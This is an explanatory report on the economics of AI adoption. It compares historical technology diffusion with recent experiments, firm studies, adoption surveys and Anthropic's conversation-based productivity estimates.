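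A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned a long shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. Owners first replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shaft. This saved some fuel, but the machines still had to stand near the shaft, and the whole shaft had to turn even when only a few machines were in use.

The larger gain came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. A factory could then arrange its machines in the order of the work, stop one without stopping the rest, and use a lighter single-storey building. But this often meant building a new factory when the old one still worked. Electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of factories' mechanical power in 1899 and only slightly more than half by the early 1920s.

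Manufacturing TFP then grew about 5 percentage points a year faster in the 1920s than in the previous decade, and David found that the spread of electric motors could statistically account for about half of the acceleration. This doesn't prove that the motors caused it, since firms that bought motors may also have been better managed. Still, electrification is an example of broad automation with a fairly sudden payoff, because the gains came from ordinary production in many industries and much of the increase arrived within one decade, after nearly forty years of preparation.

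### Later improvements in oil refining

A technology may also pay off gradually because engineers keep improving it. The economist John Enos studied this in American oil refining, where new processes turned more of each barrel into petrol. One of these, cracking, breaks the large molecules in heavy oil into smaller ones. In a 1958 article, *A Measure of the Rate of Technological Progress in the Petroleum Refining Industry*, Enos separated what refiners saved by introducing each new process from what they saved by improving it later.

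Introducing the new processes cut costs by an average of about 1.5 percent a year, and improving them cut costs by about 4.5 percent a year. Over twenty years, those rates would reduce costs by 26 percent and 60 percent, respectively.

The improvements couldn't have happened without the original inventions, so the comparison doesn't show that inventions matter less. Jones and Tonetti make a similar point about firms such as Apple and Google. New firms look unimportant to growth if we count only their first year, but essential if we include everything they later produce. For AI, Enos's result mainly means that testing a new system at release may miss most of what firms eventually gain from it. The result is weak evidence about breadth, because all these savings came from a single industry.

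### Ninety years to replace the operator

AT&T was better placed than most firms to automate quickly. It had plenty of money, understood automatic switching, and made its own equipment. Yet although an inventor devised a mechanical switch in March 1889, AT&T's first dial telephones went into service only in November 1919, in Norfolk, Virginia. Dial service replaced the last operators in June 1978, on California's Santa Catalina Island.

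Feigenbaum and Gross (2023), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, used AT&T's archives to find out what held back the automation of telephone operators' work. Operators made up more than half of AT&T's workforce in the 1920s, and the company had built its equipment, prices, billing and customer service around them.

Differences in exchange size explain much of the remaining delay. An exchange with 100 customers has to handle 4,950 possible pairs of callers, while one with 100,000 has to handle about 5 billion. Large exchanges were becoming too complex for operators, a problem that hardly existed in small towns. AT&T wanted machines mainly to stop costs from rising as cities grew.

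Feigenbaum and Gross also matched census records of telephone workers to the dates when cities switched between 1910 and 1940. After a city switched, it had far fewer operators, but more electrical engineers, mechanics, inspectors and managers. Each manager supervised fewer people on average. A count of operators alone would have missed these other changes.

Feigenbaum and Gross argue that AT&T's status as a regulated monopoly probably encouraged the investment rather than slowing it, because the company could use spending on equipment to justify higher prices. AT&T is only one company, though, and they note that other technologies spread quickly. Farmers could plant hybrid corn without changing much about how they farmed, and doctors could prescribe antibiotics without reorganising their practices.

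### Could AI spread faster?

In all four cases, the original invention accounts for only part of the gain. Railways helped factories reach new customers, electric motors needed new factories, refiners kept improving their processes, and AT&T had to adapt its whole business. Railways and electricity affected many industries, while cracking and telephone switching affected few. The timing also varied. Factory productivity surged after a long delay, refining costs fell through repeated improvements, and telephone switching changed city by city over sixty years. None of these studies measures how evenly growth was spread across industries, which the economist Arnold Harberger later tried to measure.

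AI could spread faster than earlier technologies because it is software. The owner of an accounts office can subscribe to a new model without putting up a building, and the model's developer can improve it for every customer at once. A factory owner in 1900 had to wait until the old building wore out. But computers also ran on software, and Inference Magazine reports that home computers took about 30 years to reach half of households, roughly as long as electric lighting. Generative AI has reached half of American workers much sooner, though far fewer use it daily.

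AI is also improving faster than electric motors or telephone switches did. This makes more tasks worth automating each year, but it can give firms a reason to wait. A firm that expects next year's system to handle an entire workflow may not want to spend six months redesigning that workflow around this year's system.

The biggest difference may be that AI can help to install itself. A dynamo couldn't redesign a factory, but an AI system can write the software that connects it to a firm's records, convert old files and train the staff. At AT&T, such a system might have rewritten the billing procedures in weeks, but it could not have installed switches in thousands of exchanges or taught millions of customers to dial. The physical part of the work can still be slow, as it has been with self-driving cars. Jones notes that people still do most of the driving more than twenty years after the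 2005 desert race for driverless vehicles organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency.

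## Experiments with workers and firms

To measure how much AI helps the people who already use it, researchers compare similar workers or firms with and without it. In a randomised experiment, they assign the AI at random, so the two groups should otherwise be alike. In a quasi-experiment, they use a difference they did not create, such as a company giving a tool to one team months before another. They then have to assume that the groups would otherwise have changed in similar ways. Most studies cover one task or one job, and very few cover a whole firm.

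### Single tasks

The best-known early experiments gave people a short task that suited a chatbot. In 2023, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang asked 444 college-educated professionals to write documents such as press releases, and gave ChatGPT to a random group. Alex Imas's *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a review of such studies, reports that the ChatGPT users finished 0.8 standard deviations faster. A gain that large would typically move a writer of average speed ahead of about 79 percent of the others. Graders who didn't know who had used ChatGPT also rated the users' work higher. Acemoglu's 40 percent gain for writing comes from this experiment.

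Another 2023 experiment gave GPT-4 to some of the 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants who took part. On tasks within the model's abilities, those who used it worked 25 percent faster and produced better work. On a task beyond its abilities, they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than consultants without it, apparently because they trusted the model's confident but wrong output. The average gain therefore depends on which tasks the researchers choose.

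The 56 percent gain for programmers, which Acemoglu left out, came from freelancers writing a simple web server. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) puts the uncertainty range at 21 to 89 percent. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, object that the task is unlike most programming and that the models had probably learned from many similar programs.

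One of the strongest recent trials, published in 2026, compared AI-supported mammogram screening with the usual Swedish practice of having two radiologists read each mammogram. Among the 105,934 women in the trial, the AI group needed 44 percent fewer readings, and radiologists found 29 percent more cancers in that group. Doctors also found 12 percent fewer cancers between screenings in the AI group, which suggests that some of the extra cancers detected at screening were clinically important. The trial took place in one country with experienced radiologists, and a hospital's total saving depends on how much of its work is reading mammograms.

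A short experiment that only times a task can also miss later drawbacks, such as workers learning less. Shen and Tamkin, whom Trammell cited on learning from one's own tasks, asked 52 software engineers to use a programming library that was new to them. Those with AI finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. They then scored 50 percent on a quiz about the library, compared with 67 percent for the others, and the gap was largest on debugging questions.

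### Customer service

Customer service was the first whole job that researchers studied closely, partly because companies already count how many problems each worker resolves. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed 5,172 support agents at a software company as it gradually introduced an AI assistant. Agents with the assistant resolved 14 to 15 percent more problems an hour. The least experienced gained 30 to 35 percent, while the most skilled gained little and sometimes gave slightly worse service. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, similarly found that agents replied faster with AI, though the tool may have disrupted the best agents' routines.

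In a later Alibaba experiment, AI conducted some of the chats itself. Wang, Zhu and colleagues studied 647 workers and 680,676 chats in August 2024 (*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, 2026). Workers in the treatment group supervised the AI on standard problems and took over when it failed, while those in the control group handled every chat themselves. Only 5.8 percent of chats were standard enough for the AI. Those chats became 16.8 percent shorter, but customers rated them 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale.

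The effect varied widely between chats. The AI finished 35 percent of its chats alone, and these were 65 percent shorter than similar chats with a person. When the AI couldn't solve a problem and a worker took over, the chat took 19 percent longer than if a person had handled it from the start. When a worker took over because software had detected an annoyed customer, the chat took 41 percent longer and the rating fell by almost a point. Workers also put less effort into those chats, perhaps because they thought the customer was already lost.

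Across all chats, the average length fell by 3.2 percent. The AI's own chats explain only about 1 percentage point of this (a 16.8 percent saving on 5.8 percent of chats), assuming they would otherwise have been about as long as the rest. Much of the remainder came from chats the AI did not handle, which became 1.8 percent shorter and earned slightly higher ratings because workers switched between customers less often. A researcher who measured only the automated chats would have missed this more valuable effect.

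Chat length isn't the same as working time, however, because each worker handled about three chats at once. A chat that the AI finished alone may have freed more or less of the worker's attention than its length suggests. Good evidence also arrives slowly. Wang and colleagues published this experiment 21 months after it took place, and much better models were available by then.

### Programmers who were slower with AI

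Programming has been the subject of more experiments than any other job. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three trials at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, with 4,867 developers in total. An early assistant that suggested the next lines of code raised the number of completed tasks by an estimated 26 percent, though the data are consistent with an increase of anywhere from about 6 to 46 percent.

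The trials measured completed tasks by counting pull requests, the code changes that a programmer submits together for colleagues to review. Becker and colleagues at METR point out that this count can rise without more output if programmers split the same work into smaller pieces. They therefore fixed the tasks in advance. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real jobs, such as fixing a bug, in large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for each job.

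The developers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI. Before starting, they had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 percent. Economists and AI experts had predicted a cut of almost 40 percent. The freelancers who wrote the web server underestimated their gain, putting it at about 35 percent when the measured gain was 56 percent.

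Because the study had only 16 developers, the slowdown could be anywhere from 2 to 39 percent. The developers also knew their projects extremely well and had to meet high standards, so AI had less to offer them than it would a newcomer. The result is good evidence that impressive AI tools could fail to help skilled people in early 2025, but poor evidence about later tools. One participant warned in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that anyone still citing the result three months later would be making a mistake.

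### Programmers who refused to work without AI

METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The following February, METR (2026) reported that AI had cut the original developers' time by about 18 percent and the new developers' time by 4 percent. Both estimates are compatible with no effect. METR considers them unreliable, and probably too low, because developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

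Some developers refused to take part in METR's later trial, and METR made this worse by cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Of those who did take part, 30 to 50 percent said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. A participant in the first trial had also held back important or daunting tasks, so the 19 percent slowdown measured there may partly reflect which tasks participants chose to submit.

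Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour by hand, and AI would cut the time by 5 percent on seven of them and by 60 percent on the other three. AI would save 21.5 percent of the total time, but if the developer holds back those three tasks and submits only the first seven, the experiment will measure a saving of 5 percent. People hold back more tasks as AI improves.

Timing the work has become harder too. A developer can start an AI agent on one task and do something else until it finishes, so it isn't clear how many minutes each task took. METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, or giving everyone the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer to use AI for all of their tasks or none. Developers would then have no reason to hold back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part.

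Experiments can overstate AI's gains if researchers choose tasks that suit it. In *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, Bennett (2026) has registered a plan to test whether AI helps programmers less when they receive the requirements as an interview transcript, which is closer to how clients describe what they want.

### From code to finished software

Researchers can avoid the problem of refusals by studying companies where programmers choose when to start using AI, though the groups are then harder to compare. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied Microsoft's introduction of two coding agents, Claude Code and Copilot CLI, in early 2026. They used the records of engineers who never tried the agents to predict how many pull requests the users would have completed without the agents. The users completed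 24 percent more than predicted, with a range of about 15 to 34 percent, and the gain did not clearly fade over four months. Microsoft's engineers already had older AI tools, so this gain was in addition to any from those tools.

When Murphy-Hill and colleagues tested their method on a false starting date, it correctly found almost no effect. But the test doesn't rule out, for example, that some engineers installed the agent because they were starting a big coding project and would have completed more pull requests anyway. The researchers work for Microsoft, which sells such tools.

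He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company that paid for unlimited use of AI tools. In June 2025, its technology chief set a goal of doubling pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company nearly reached it in the tenth month. A developer's pull requests rose by about 12 percent when they started using AI and kept rising as they gained experience. After allowing for changes that affected everyone, He and colleagues attribute a gain of roughly 50 percent to AI. The pull requests also became larger, so developers weren't simply splitting up their work.

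Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests as before and increasingly approved them without comment, while software took over much of the reviewing. By April 2026 the company was not having to undo a larger share of its changes, so quality had not visibly suffered, but some faults take years to appear. Older parts of the company's code hardly benefited. Other firms would probably see smaller gains, since this company was unusually keen on AI and had set a public target.

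AI tools can help developers write much more code without a matching increase in finished software or its use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. They compared AI users with similar developers before and after the users adopted three generations of tools. The number of commits, or saved code changes, rose by 40 percent with tools that complete lines of code. The cumulative gain was 140 percent with interactive agents and 180 percent with autonomous agents. Gains in finished releases were much smaller. In four major app stores, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total app use did not rise.

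They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assume between tasks. This is direct evidence of weak links in the industry where AI has advanced furthest. The estimate may understate the eventual gain, because people need time to find and adopt new apps.

### Whole working weeks

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) studied whole working weeks in a six-month trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, which adds AI to email, documents and video meetings. The trial covered 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. About half of the workers, chosen at random, received Copilot, and Microsoft's software recorded how everyone spent their time.

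| Hours a week | Before the trial | Change from having access | Change for regular users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 11.7 | −1.3 | −3.6 |
| Blocks of time without email | 26.2 | +1.4 | +4.0 |
| Video meetings | 5.2 | no clear change | no clear change |
| Writing in Word | 1.6 | no clear change | no clear change |

Workers who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks spent 31 percent less time on email but replied to about as many conversations. Access to Copilot saved an average of 1.3 hours a week, or about 3 percent of a 40-hour week. About a quarter of that saving came from outside regular working hours, such as evenings, so workers got some of the benefit as free time.

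Meetings took as long as before, even though workers used Copilot in meetings more than anywhere else. Dillon and colleagues think this is because workers can on their own change how they handle email, but have to agree with colleagues before shortening a meeting. The typical worker had only one close colleague with Copilot, so the trial couldn't show what would happen if an entire team had it. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report on the same trial, found that meeting time fell significantly at about as many firms as it rose significantly.

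The trial didn't measure output. Workers completed about as many documents as before, although regular users took around 25 percent less time on those they wrote with colleagues. The freed hours may have gone into better thinking, work outside Microsoft's programs, or nothing in particular. Copilot was new and fairly weak at the time. But the firms had volunteered to try it early, and even so, the share of weeks in which workers used it ranged from 6 percent at one firm to 75 percent at another.

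### How 30 percent becomes 1 percent

A saving on one task shrinks in several steps before it reaches a firm's output. Suppose an experiment finds that AI cuts the time to write a report by 30 percent, and a consulting firm whose 100 staff work a total of 4,000 hours a week then buys the tool. The numbers below are invented.

| | Hours a week | Share of the firm's hours |
|---|---|---|
| Writing reports | 800 | 20% |
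| Reports similar to those in the experiment | 480 | 12% |
| Similar reports that staff write with AI | 240 | 6% |
| Time saved, at 30 percent | 72 | 1.8% |
| Time saved after 12 extra hours of checking | 60 | 1.5% |
| Saved time that goes into more client work | 40 | 1.0% |

The experiment was correct, but the firm produces only about 1 percent more. If AI suited every report, everyone used it, nobody needed to do extra checking, and all the saved time went into client work, the gain would be 6 percent. Training and better models could therefore raise the gain considerably. To gain more than 6 percent, the firm would have to save more than 30 percent of the time on each report, use AI for other tasks, or reorganise its work, for example by having AI do several steps before anyone checks the result.

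### Whole firms

*Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) reports a field experiment with 515 fast-growing startups that tested what happens when firms look for such changes. According to *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, all of the startups received access to leading AI models, credits to pay for them and technical training. A randomly chosen group of founders also studied cases of firms that had reorganised their production, teams and business models around AI, while the other founders attended workshops on general business skills.

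The founders who studied the cases found 44 percent more uses for AI, mostly in product development and strategy. Their firms completed 12 percent more tasks, were 18 percent more likely to win paying customers, and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. They wanted about 40 percent less outside investment, and their demand for workers didn't change. Since both groups had the same tools, the difference came from knowing where to use them. This is the best experimental evidence that reorganisation matters, and it suggests that trials that only give people AI underestimate its potential.

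The revenue figure may not reflect what a typical firm gained, because the gains were largest among the top tenth. Suppose that in a group of ten startups, nine earn $1,000 each and one earns $11,000. In a second group, nine also earn $1,000 each but one earns $29,000. The second group earns 1.9 times as much in total, although nine of its firms earn no more than those in the first. The programme also lasted only ten weeks, and young firms can double their revenue by winning a few customers. One startup in the study went from no revenue to $40,000 with four customers. A bank or hospital could hardly grow that fast, and it would first have to change existing procedures.

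An earlier experiment with 640 small businesses in Kenya had less encouraging results. For five months, some owners could ask a GPT-4 assistant for advice through WhatsApp, while others received an ordinary business guide. On average, the assistant had no clear effect on revenue or profit, but businesses that had been doing well gained about 15 percent, while struggling ones did 8 to 10 percent worse.

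For established firms, the evidence comes from quasi-experiments. A study of more than 12,000 European firms between 2019 and 2024, also in Imas's review, found that adopting AI raised labour productivity by about 4 percent, with larger gains in firms that spent more on training. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) used Census Bureau data on American manufacturers for 2017 and 2021, before most firms had heard of generative AI. Factories that adopted AI became less productive at first and gained later, and older businesses had the largest early losses. If a trial stopped after six months, researchers could mistake these early losses for a failure of the technology.

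Another quasi-experiment, reported in UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Generative AI is changing how startups scale*, covers nearly 95,000 American startups founded between 2018 and 2021. Those most exposed to generative AI cut employment by about 8 percent after ChatGPT's release, while their output rose. Interest rates also rose sharply in this period, making it harder for startups to raise money, and this may account for some of the job cuts. *AI-Native Firms* finds that startups built around AI have 25 percent fewer staff than others in the same industry but are worth about as much. This comparison doesn't establish that AI is the cause, because founders who build such firms may differ in other ways, and investors may be paying for hopes about AI rather than current output.

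### Customers taken from rivals

Even a perfect experiment on firms can overstate the gain to the economy. Suppose two shops each sell $100 worth of goods a day. One gets AI and takes $8 of daily sales from the other. It now sells $108 and its rival sells $92, so an experiment comparing them would show a 17 percent gain, although customers are buying no more in total than before.

Nobody knows how much this matters for AI. In seven field experiments in online retail, customer-service chatbots raised sales by as much as 16 percent, but some of those customers might otherwise have bought from another seller. The startups' extra revenue in Kim and colleagues' experiment could also have come partly from competitors. If rivals copy what works, however, the comparison group improves too, and the experiment can understate the gain.

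Studies of whole markets can capture some of these effects. Reimers and Waldfogel found that the number of new books tripled between 2022 and 2025 as authors began using language models. Average quality fell, mostly because of new authors, but the top thousand books released each month in each category were better than before. They estimate that readers could eventually get 25 to 50 percent more value from the market. To measure the full effect by experiment, researchers would have to give AI to every firm in some towns or industries and to none in others, which is hardly possible when anyone can subscribe to a chatbot.

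## Surveys and usage records

These experiments don't show how many people use AI or for how much of their work. To find out, researchers survey firms and workers, or study AI companies' records of what customers ask the AI to do.

### What executives report

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026. About 69 percent of the firms used AI, most often to generate text. More than two thirds of the executives used it themselves in a typical week, but average use was 1.5 hours a week. More than 90 percent said AI had not affected employment at their firm over the previous three years, and 89 percent said it had not affected labour productivity, measured as sales per employee.

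The survey is good evidence against large effects at most firms, but weak evidence against small ones. If AI saves a firm's staff 2 percent of their time and they turn all of it into sales, sales per employee rise by about 2 percent. An executive whose sales go up or down by 10 percent in an ordinary year would hardly notice a change that small.

The same executives expect AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4 percent over the next three years, or about 0.5 percent a year. American executives expect a three-year gain of 2.25 percent. Across the four countries, executives expect output to rise by 0.8 percent and employment to fall by 0.7 percent, so about half of the productivity gain would come from employing fewer people. American employees expect AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5 percent. Executives know more than employees about hiring plans, but most have not yet seen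 any effect from AI on which to base a forecast.

### Why adoption figures disagree

Yotzov and colleagues note that recent estimates of AI adoption differ by more than a factor of ten. The US Census Bureau's figures are among the lowest. Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reported that between 17 and 20 percent of American businesses used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026. TechInformed gives just over 21 percent for the second quarter. At the high end, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, found that 89 percent of respondents' organisations regularly used AI in at least one part of the business.

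Much of this gap reflects firm size. The Census Bureau's main figure gives a plumbing company with five employees the same weight as a bank with 50,000, and large firms use AI more. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 18 percent of American firms used AI around the end of 2025, but that those firms employed 32 percent of workers. Organisations with at least $1 billion in yearly revenue are a tiny fraction of all businesses, but they employed more than a third of McKinsey's respondents.

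Size can't explain the whole difference, since the 69 percent in *Firm Data on AI* is still more than twice 32 percent. The paper covered three other countries and surveyed senior executives. It also recorded specific uses, such as "visual content creation", which may have reminded executives of tools they would not otherwise have counted as AI.

The wording of a survey question can greatly affect measured AI adoption. The Census Bureau asked whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services" until November 2025, when it began asking about "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). A furniture maker that uses a chatbot only to write job advertisements would probably have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. Measured adoption rose from about 9 percent in mid-2025 to 18 percent by the end of the year, partly because of the new question. Adoption measured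 with the old wording was also growing quickly, and *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) puts the increase at 68 percent in the year to September 2025.

Allen compares the share of firms that reported using AI, 18 percent, with the share of workers who said in November 2025 that they used generative AI for their jobs, about 41 percent. Those firms employed only 32 percent of workers, so they could not account for the 41 percent even if all their staff used AI. Some people evidently use AI at firms that don't report any, perhaps through a personal account, although the two surveys don't cover exactly the same workplaces.

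The share of workers who use AI depends on how often someone has to use it to count as a user. In August 2026, 53 percent of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32 percent used it at least a few times a week, and 16 percent used it daily, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*.

| What the survey counts | Share | Period |
|---|---|---|
| American firms using AI (Bonney and colleagues) | 18% | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 |
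| The same, weighted by number of workers | 32% | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 |
| Firms in four countries using AI (Yotzov and colleagues) | 69% | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 |
| Organisations regularly using AI (Tinkoff and colleagues) | 89% | May–June 2026 |
| American workers using AI a few times a year or more (Gallup) | 53% | August 2026 |
| American workers using AI daily (Gallup) | 16% | August 2026 |

For predicting economic effects, none of these rows is as useful as the share of working hours in which people use AI.

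### Hours used and hours saved

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming estimate this share from a quarterly survey of American adults. In the second quarter of 2026, 39.2 percent of workers had used generative AI for their jobs in the previous week, according to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* Averaged over all workers, including those who don't use AI, workers spent 6.3 percent of their hours using it and saved time equal to 2.2 percent of their hours. Those who had used it that week saved about 5.5 percent of their working hours, or a little over two hours of a 40-hour week.

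Together, the figures also show how much time AI saves when people use it. For every 100 hours of work, people spent 6.3 hours using AI and said the same work would have taken 2.2 hours longer without it. By their estimate, AI cut the time for that work from 8.5 hours to 6.3, or by about 26 percent. This is close to the 27 percent saving on labour costs that Acemoglu took from early experiments.

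FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* explains that the economists ask users how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without AI, and that the answers range from less than one hour to more than four. The question is hard to answer accurately, as the programmers in METR's first experiment showed. The top category is also too broad, because someone who saves five hours gives the same answer as someone who saves twenty.

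AI's contribution to productivity growth depends on how quickly the time it saves workers increases. The time saved rose from 1.4 percent of working hours in late 2024 to 2.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026, or about half a percentage point a year. If workers had turned all of the saved time into extra output, AI would have added about that much to yearly growth in labour productivity. The time saved barely rose in the most recent quarter, but one quarter is too short to show that it has levelled off.

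Surveys also suggest that much of the time AI saves doesn't show up in a firm's accounts. Among McKinsey's respondents who use AI in their jobs, 80 percent said it had made them more productive. Only 37 percent of respondents said AI had contributed anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as a year earlier. Costs may explain some of that gap, since about 20 percent said operating costs such as usage fees had limited their use of AI. Gallup found a similar pattern among employees in May 2026. At organisations that had introduced AI, 65 percent said it had helped their productivity, but only 14 percent strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done.

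People mostly seem to use AI to do individual tasks faster. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, while most see no change in collaboration. This matches the Copilot trial's results for email and meetings. Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity* reports that 45 percent of people who use AI for one or two purposes see a productivity benefit, as do 90 percent of those who use it for seven or more. But people who find AI helpful will look for more ways to use it, so the comparison doesn't show that adding uses makes someone more productive.

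### What people ask AI to do

AI companies have records of people's conversations with their models, so they don't have to rely on people's memories. The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports, uses a language model to match conversations with Claude to the tasks in O*NET. The records that Demirer and colleagues used came from this index.

In November 2025, people used Claude's chat service for more than 3,000 different work tasks, but the ten most common accounted for 24 percent of conversations, according to Anthropic (2026). Fixing software errors alone accounted for 6 percent. Use was more concentrated among firms that connect their own software to Claude through an application programming interface (API), where the top ten tasks made up 32 percent of traffic. Computing and mathematical tasks made up about a third of chats and nearly half of API traffic, although only about 4 percent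 of American workers have computing or mathematical jobs.

AI use reaches many kinds of work, but very unevenly. Chats became less concentrated in computing, whose share fell from 40 percent in March 2025 to 34 percent in November. Office and administrative tasks grew by 3 percentage points in three months to 13 percent of API traffic, which suggests that firms were starting to automate routine work such as handling email and documents.

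Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) also recorded what each conversation produced. Among work conversations, 20 percent produced documents and reports, 9 percent explanations and 7 percent draft emails. Around 35 percent of weekday conversations were personal, rising to almost half at weekends, so total use overstates how much people use AI for work.

The number of conversations is a poor measure of the amount of work. A typical app-building conversation uses more than three times as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) as the median conversation, while a typical explanation uses about a fifth as many as the median. Counting conversations gives the two equal weight, even though the first involves at least fifteen times as much text.

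People use ChatGPT differently. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study of consumer accounts by researchers at OpenAI and universities, found that by mid-2025 more than 70 percent of messages were unrelated to work, up from 53 percent a year earlier. Writing was the most common use at work, and programming made up a small share of messages. The study excluded the versions of ChatGPT that companies buy for their staff. Even so, the contrast shows that no single company's records represent AI use in general.

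### How much do people hand over?

Anthropic also estimates how often users hand tasks over to Claude. It counts a conversation as automated if the user gives Claude a task, such as a translation, with little further input. It counts a conversation as augmented if the user develops the work with Claude, asks for feedback or tries to learn something. In November 2025, 45 percent of chats were automated and 52 percent were augmented. The automated share was 41 percent in January and overtook the augmented share in August before falling back. Most API use was automated.

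These shares overstate how much work AI does in place of people, because Anthropic's record ends with Claude's reply. Someone might ask for a market summary in one message, which Anthropic would classify as automated, and then spend an hour checking and rewriting it.

People delegate more work to AI when they use an agent. Producing a blog post typically takes 13 exchanges between the user and Claude in a chat, but only one prompt in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's June report rates Claude's autonomy from 1 to 5 and finds it 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chats. About two thirds of this difference arises because users delegate more of the same kind of work. A gap remains even when both products use the same model, so a better way of using AI can increase delegation even if the model doesn't improve.

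### Turning conversations into a growth estimate

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) uses such records to estimate AI's effect on the American economy. The calculation has four main steps.

1. Claude reads 100,000 conversations and estimates how long each task would take with and without AI. On average, it puts the time without AI at about 90 minutes and the saving at about 80 percent, which would leave roughly 18 minutes.
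2. The researchers match the conversations to O*NET tasks and calculate a typical saving for each task.
3. They weight each task by its importance within an occupation and by that occupation's share of the country's pay. Tasks that don't appear in the conversations count as having no saving.
4. They assume that the whole economy takes up current AI over ten years, and convert the total gain into a yearly rate.

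The result is the extra 1.8 percentage points of yearly growth mentioned earlier, which would make output per hour almost 20 percent higher after ten years. Because of the third step, programming counts only in proportion to programmers' pay, however heavily programmers use Claude.

The estimate also assumes an elasticity of 1 between tasks. Suppose a bookkeeper spends 10 percent of the week writing letters to clients, and AI makes this five times as fast. If clients need no more letters than before, the bookkeeper saves 8 percent of the week and can do about 9 percent more work. With an elasticity of 1, the bookkeeper would keep spending 10 percent of the week on letters and write five times as many, though few clients want that many, and the total gain under the formula would be 17 percent. This difference is why a lower elasticity reduces Anthropic's estimate so much.

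### Testing the time savings

The 80 percent saving is the most doubtful input because nobody timed the work. Claude has only the conversation as evidence, so it has to guess how long the person would have needed without help and how long they spent on the task afterwards.

The table below shows how errors in the time estimates would change the result. The first row uses Anthropic's averages, and the errors in the other rows are invented. The table assumes that every task has the same error and keeps the elasticity of 1.

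| Assumption | Minutes without AI | Minutes with AI | Extra growth, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's estimates are right | 90 | 18 | 1.8 |
| The task would really take half as long by hand | 45 | 18 | 1.0 |
| The user spends 18 more minutes checking | 90 | 36 | 1.0 |
| One attempt in five fails, and the user redoes it by hand | 90 | 36 | 1.0 |
| Half as long by hand, plus checking | 45 | 36 | 0.2 |
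| All three | 45 | 45 | 0 |

Each error alone leaves a substantial gain, but the errors compound quickly. Failures are a concern because Anthropic reported in January that Claude succeeds less often on tasks that would take a person longer, which are the tasks with the most time to save.

Checking AI's work becomes a bigger problem as people delegate more to it. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026 AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half of their working week to read everything their agents wrote, so they built tools to keep track of the agents instead. The company still produced more code per person and closed more sales per salesperson, and individual employees' output rose as they adopted new AI tools, so the need for checking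 didn't cancel the gain. But Anthropic sells AI and employs people who are unusually skilled at using it, so few firms would get the same results.

Agents also make the records harder to interpret. When one agent starts another, its instructions can look exactly like messages a person typed, so a researcher could count a machine's time as a person's. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) analyzed coding sessions using Anthropic's ratio of time without AI to time with AI. METR checked 100 messages from its most advanced user and found no obvious mistakes, but the risk will grow as agents do more of the prompting.

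People also tend to use Claude for work it does well, and its users aren't typical workers. In the survey accompanying the June report, about 30 percent of the 9,700 respondents had computing or mathematical jobs, and only 12 percent were women. The report left out anyone with fewer than five recent sessions, so unsurprisingly, 86 percent said AI had made them faster.

The estimate could also be too low. It assumes AI won't improve for a decade, and it doesn't count gains from tasks people do with other companies' AI or from work that is better than a person would have produced alone.

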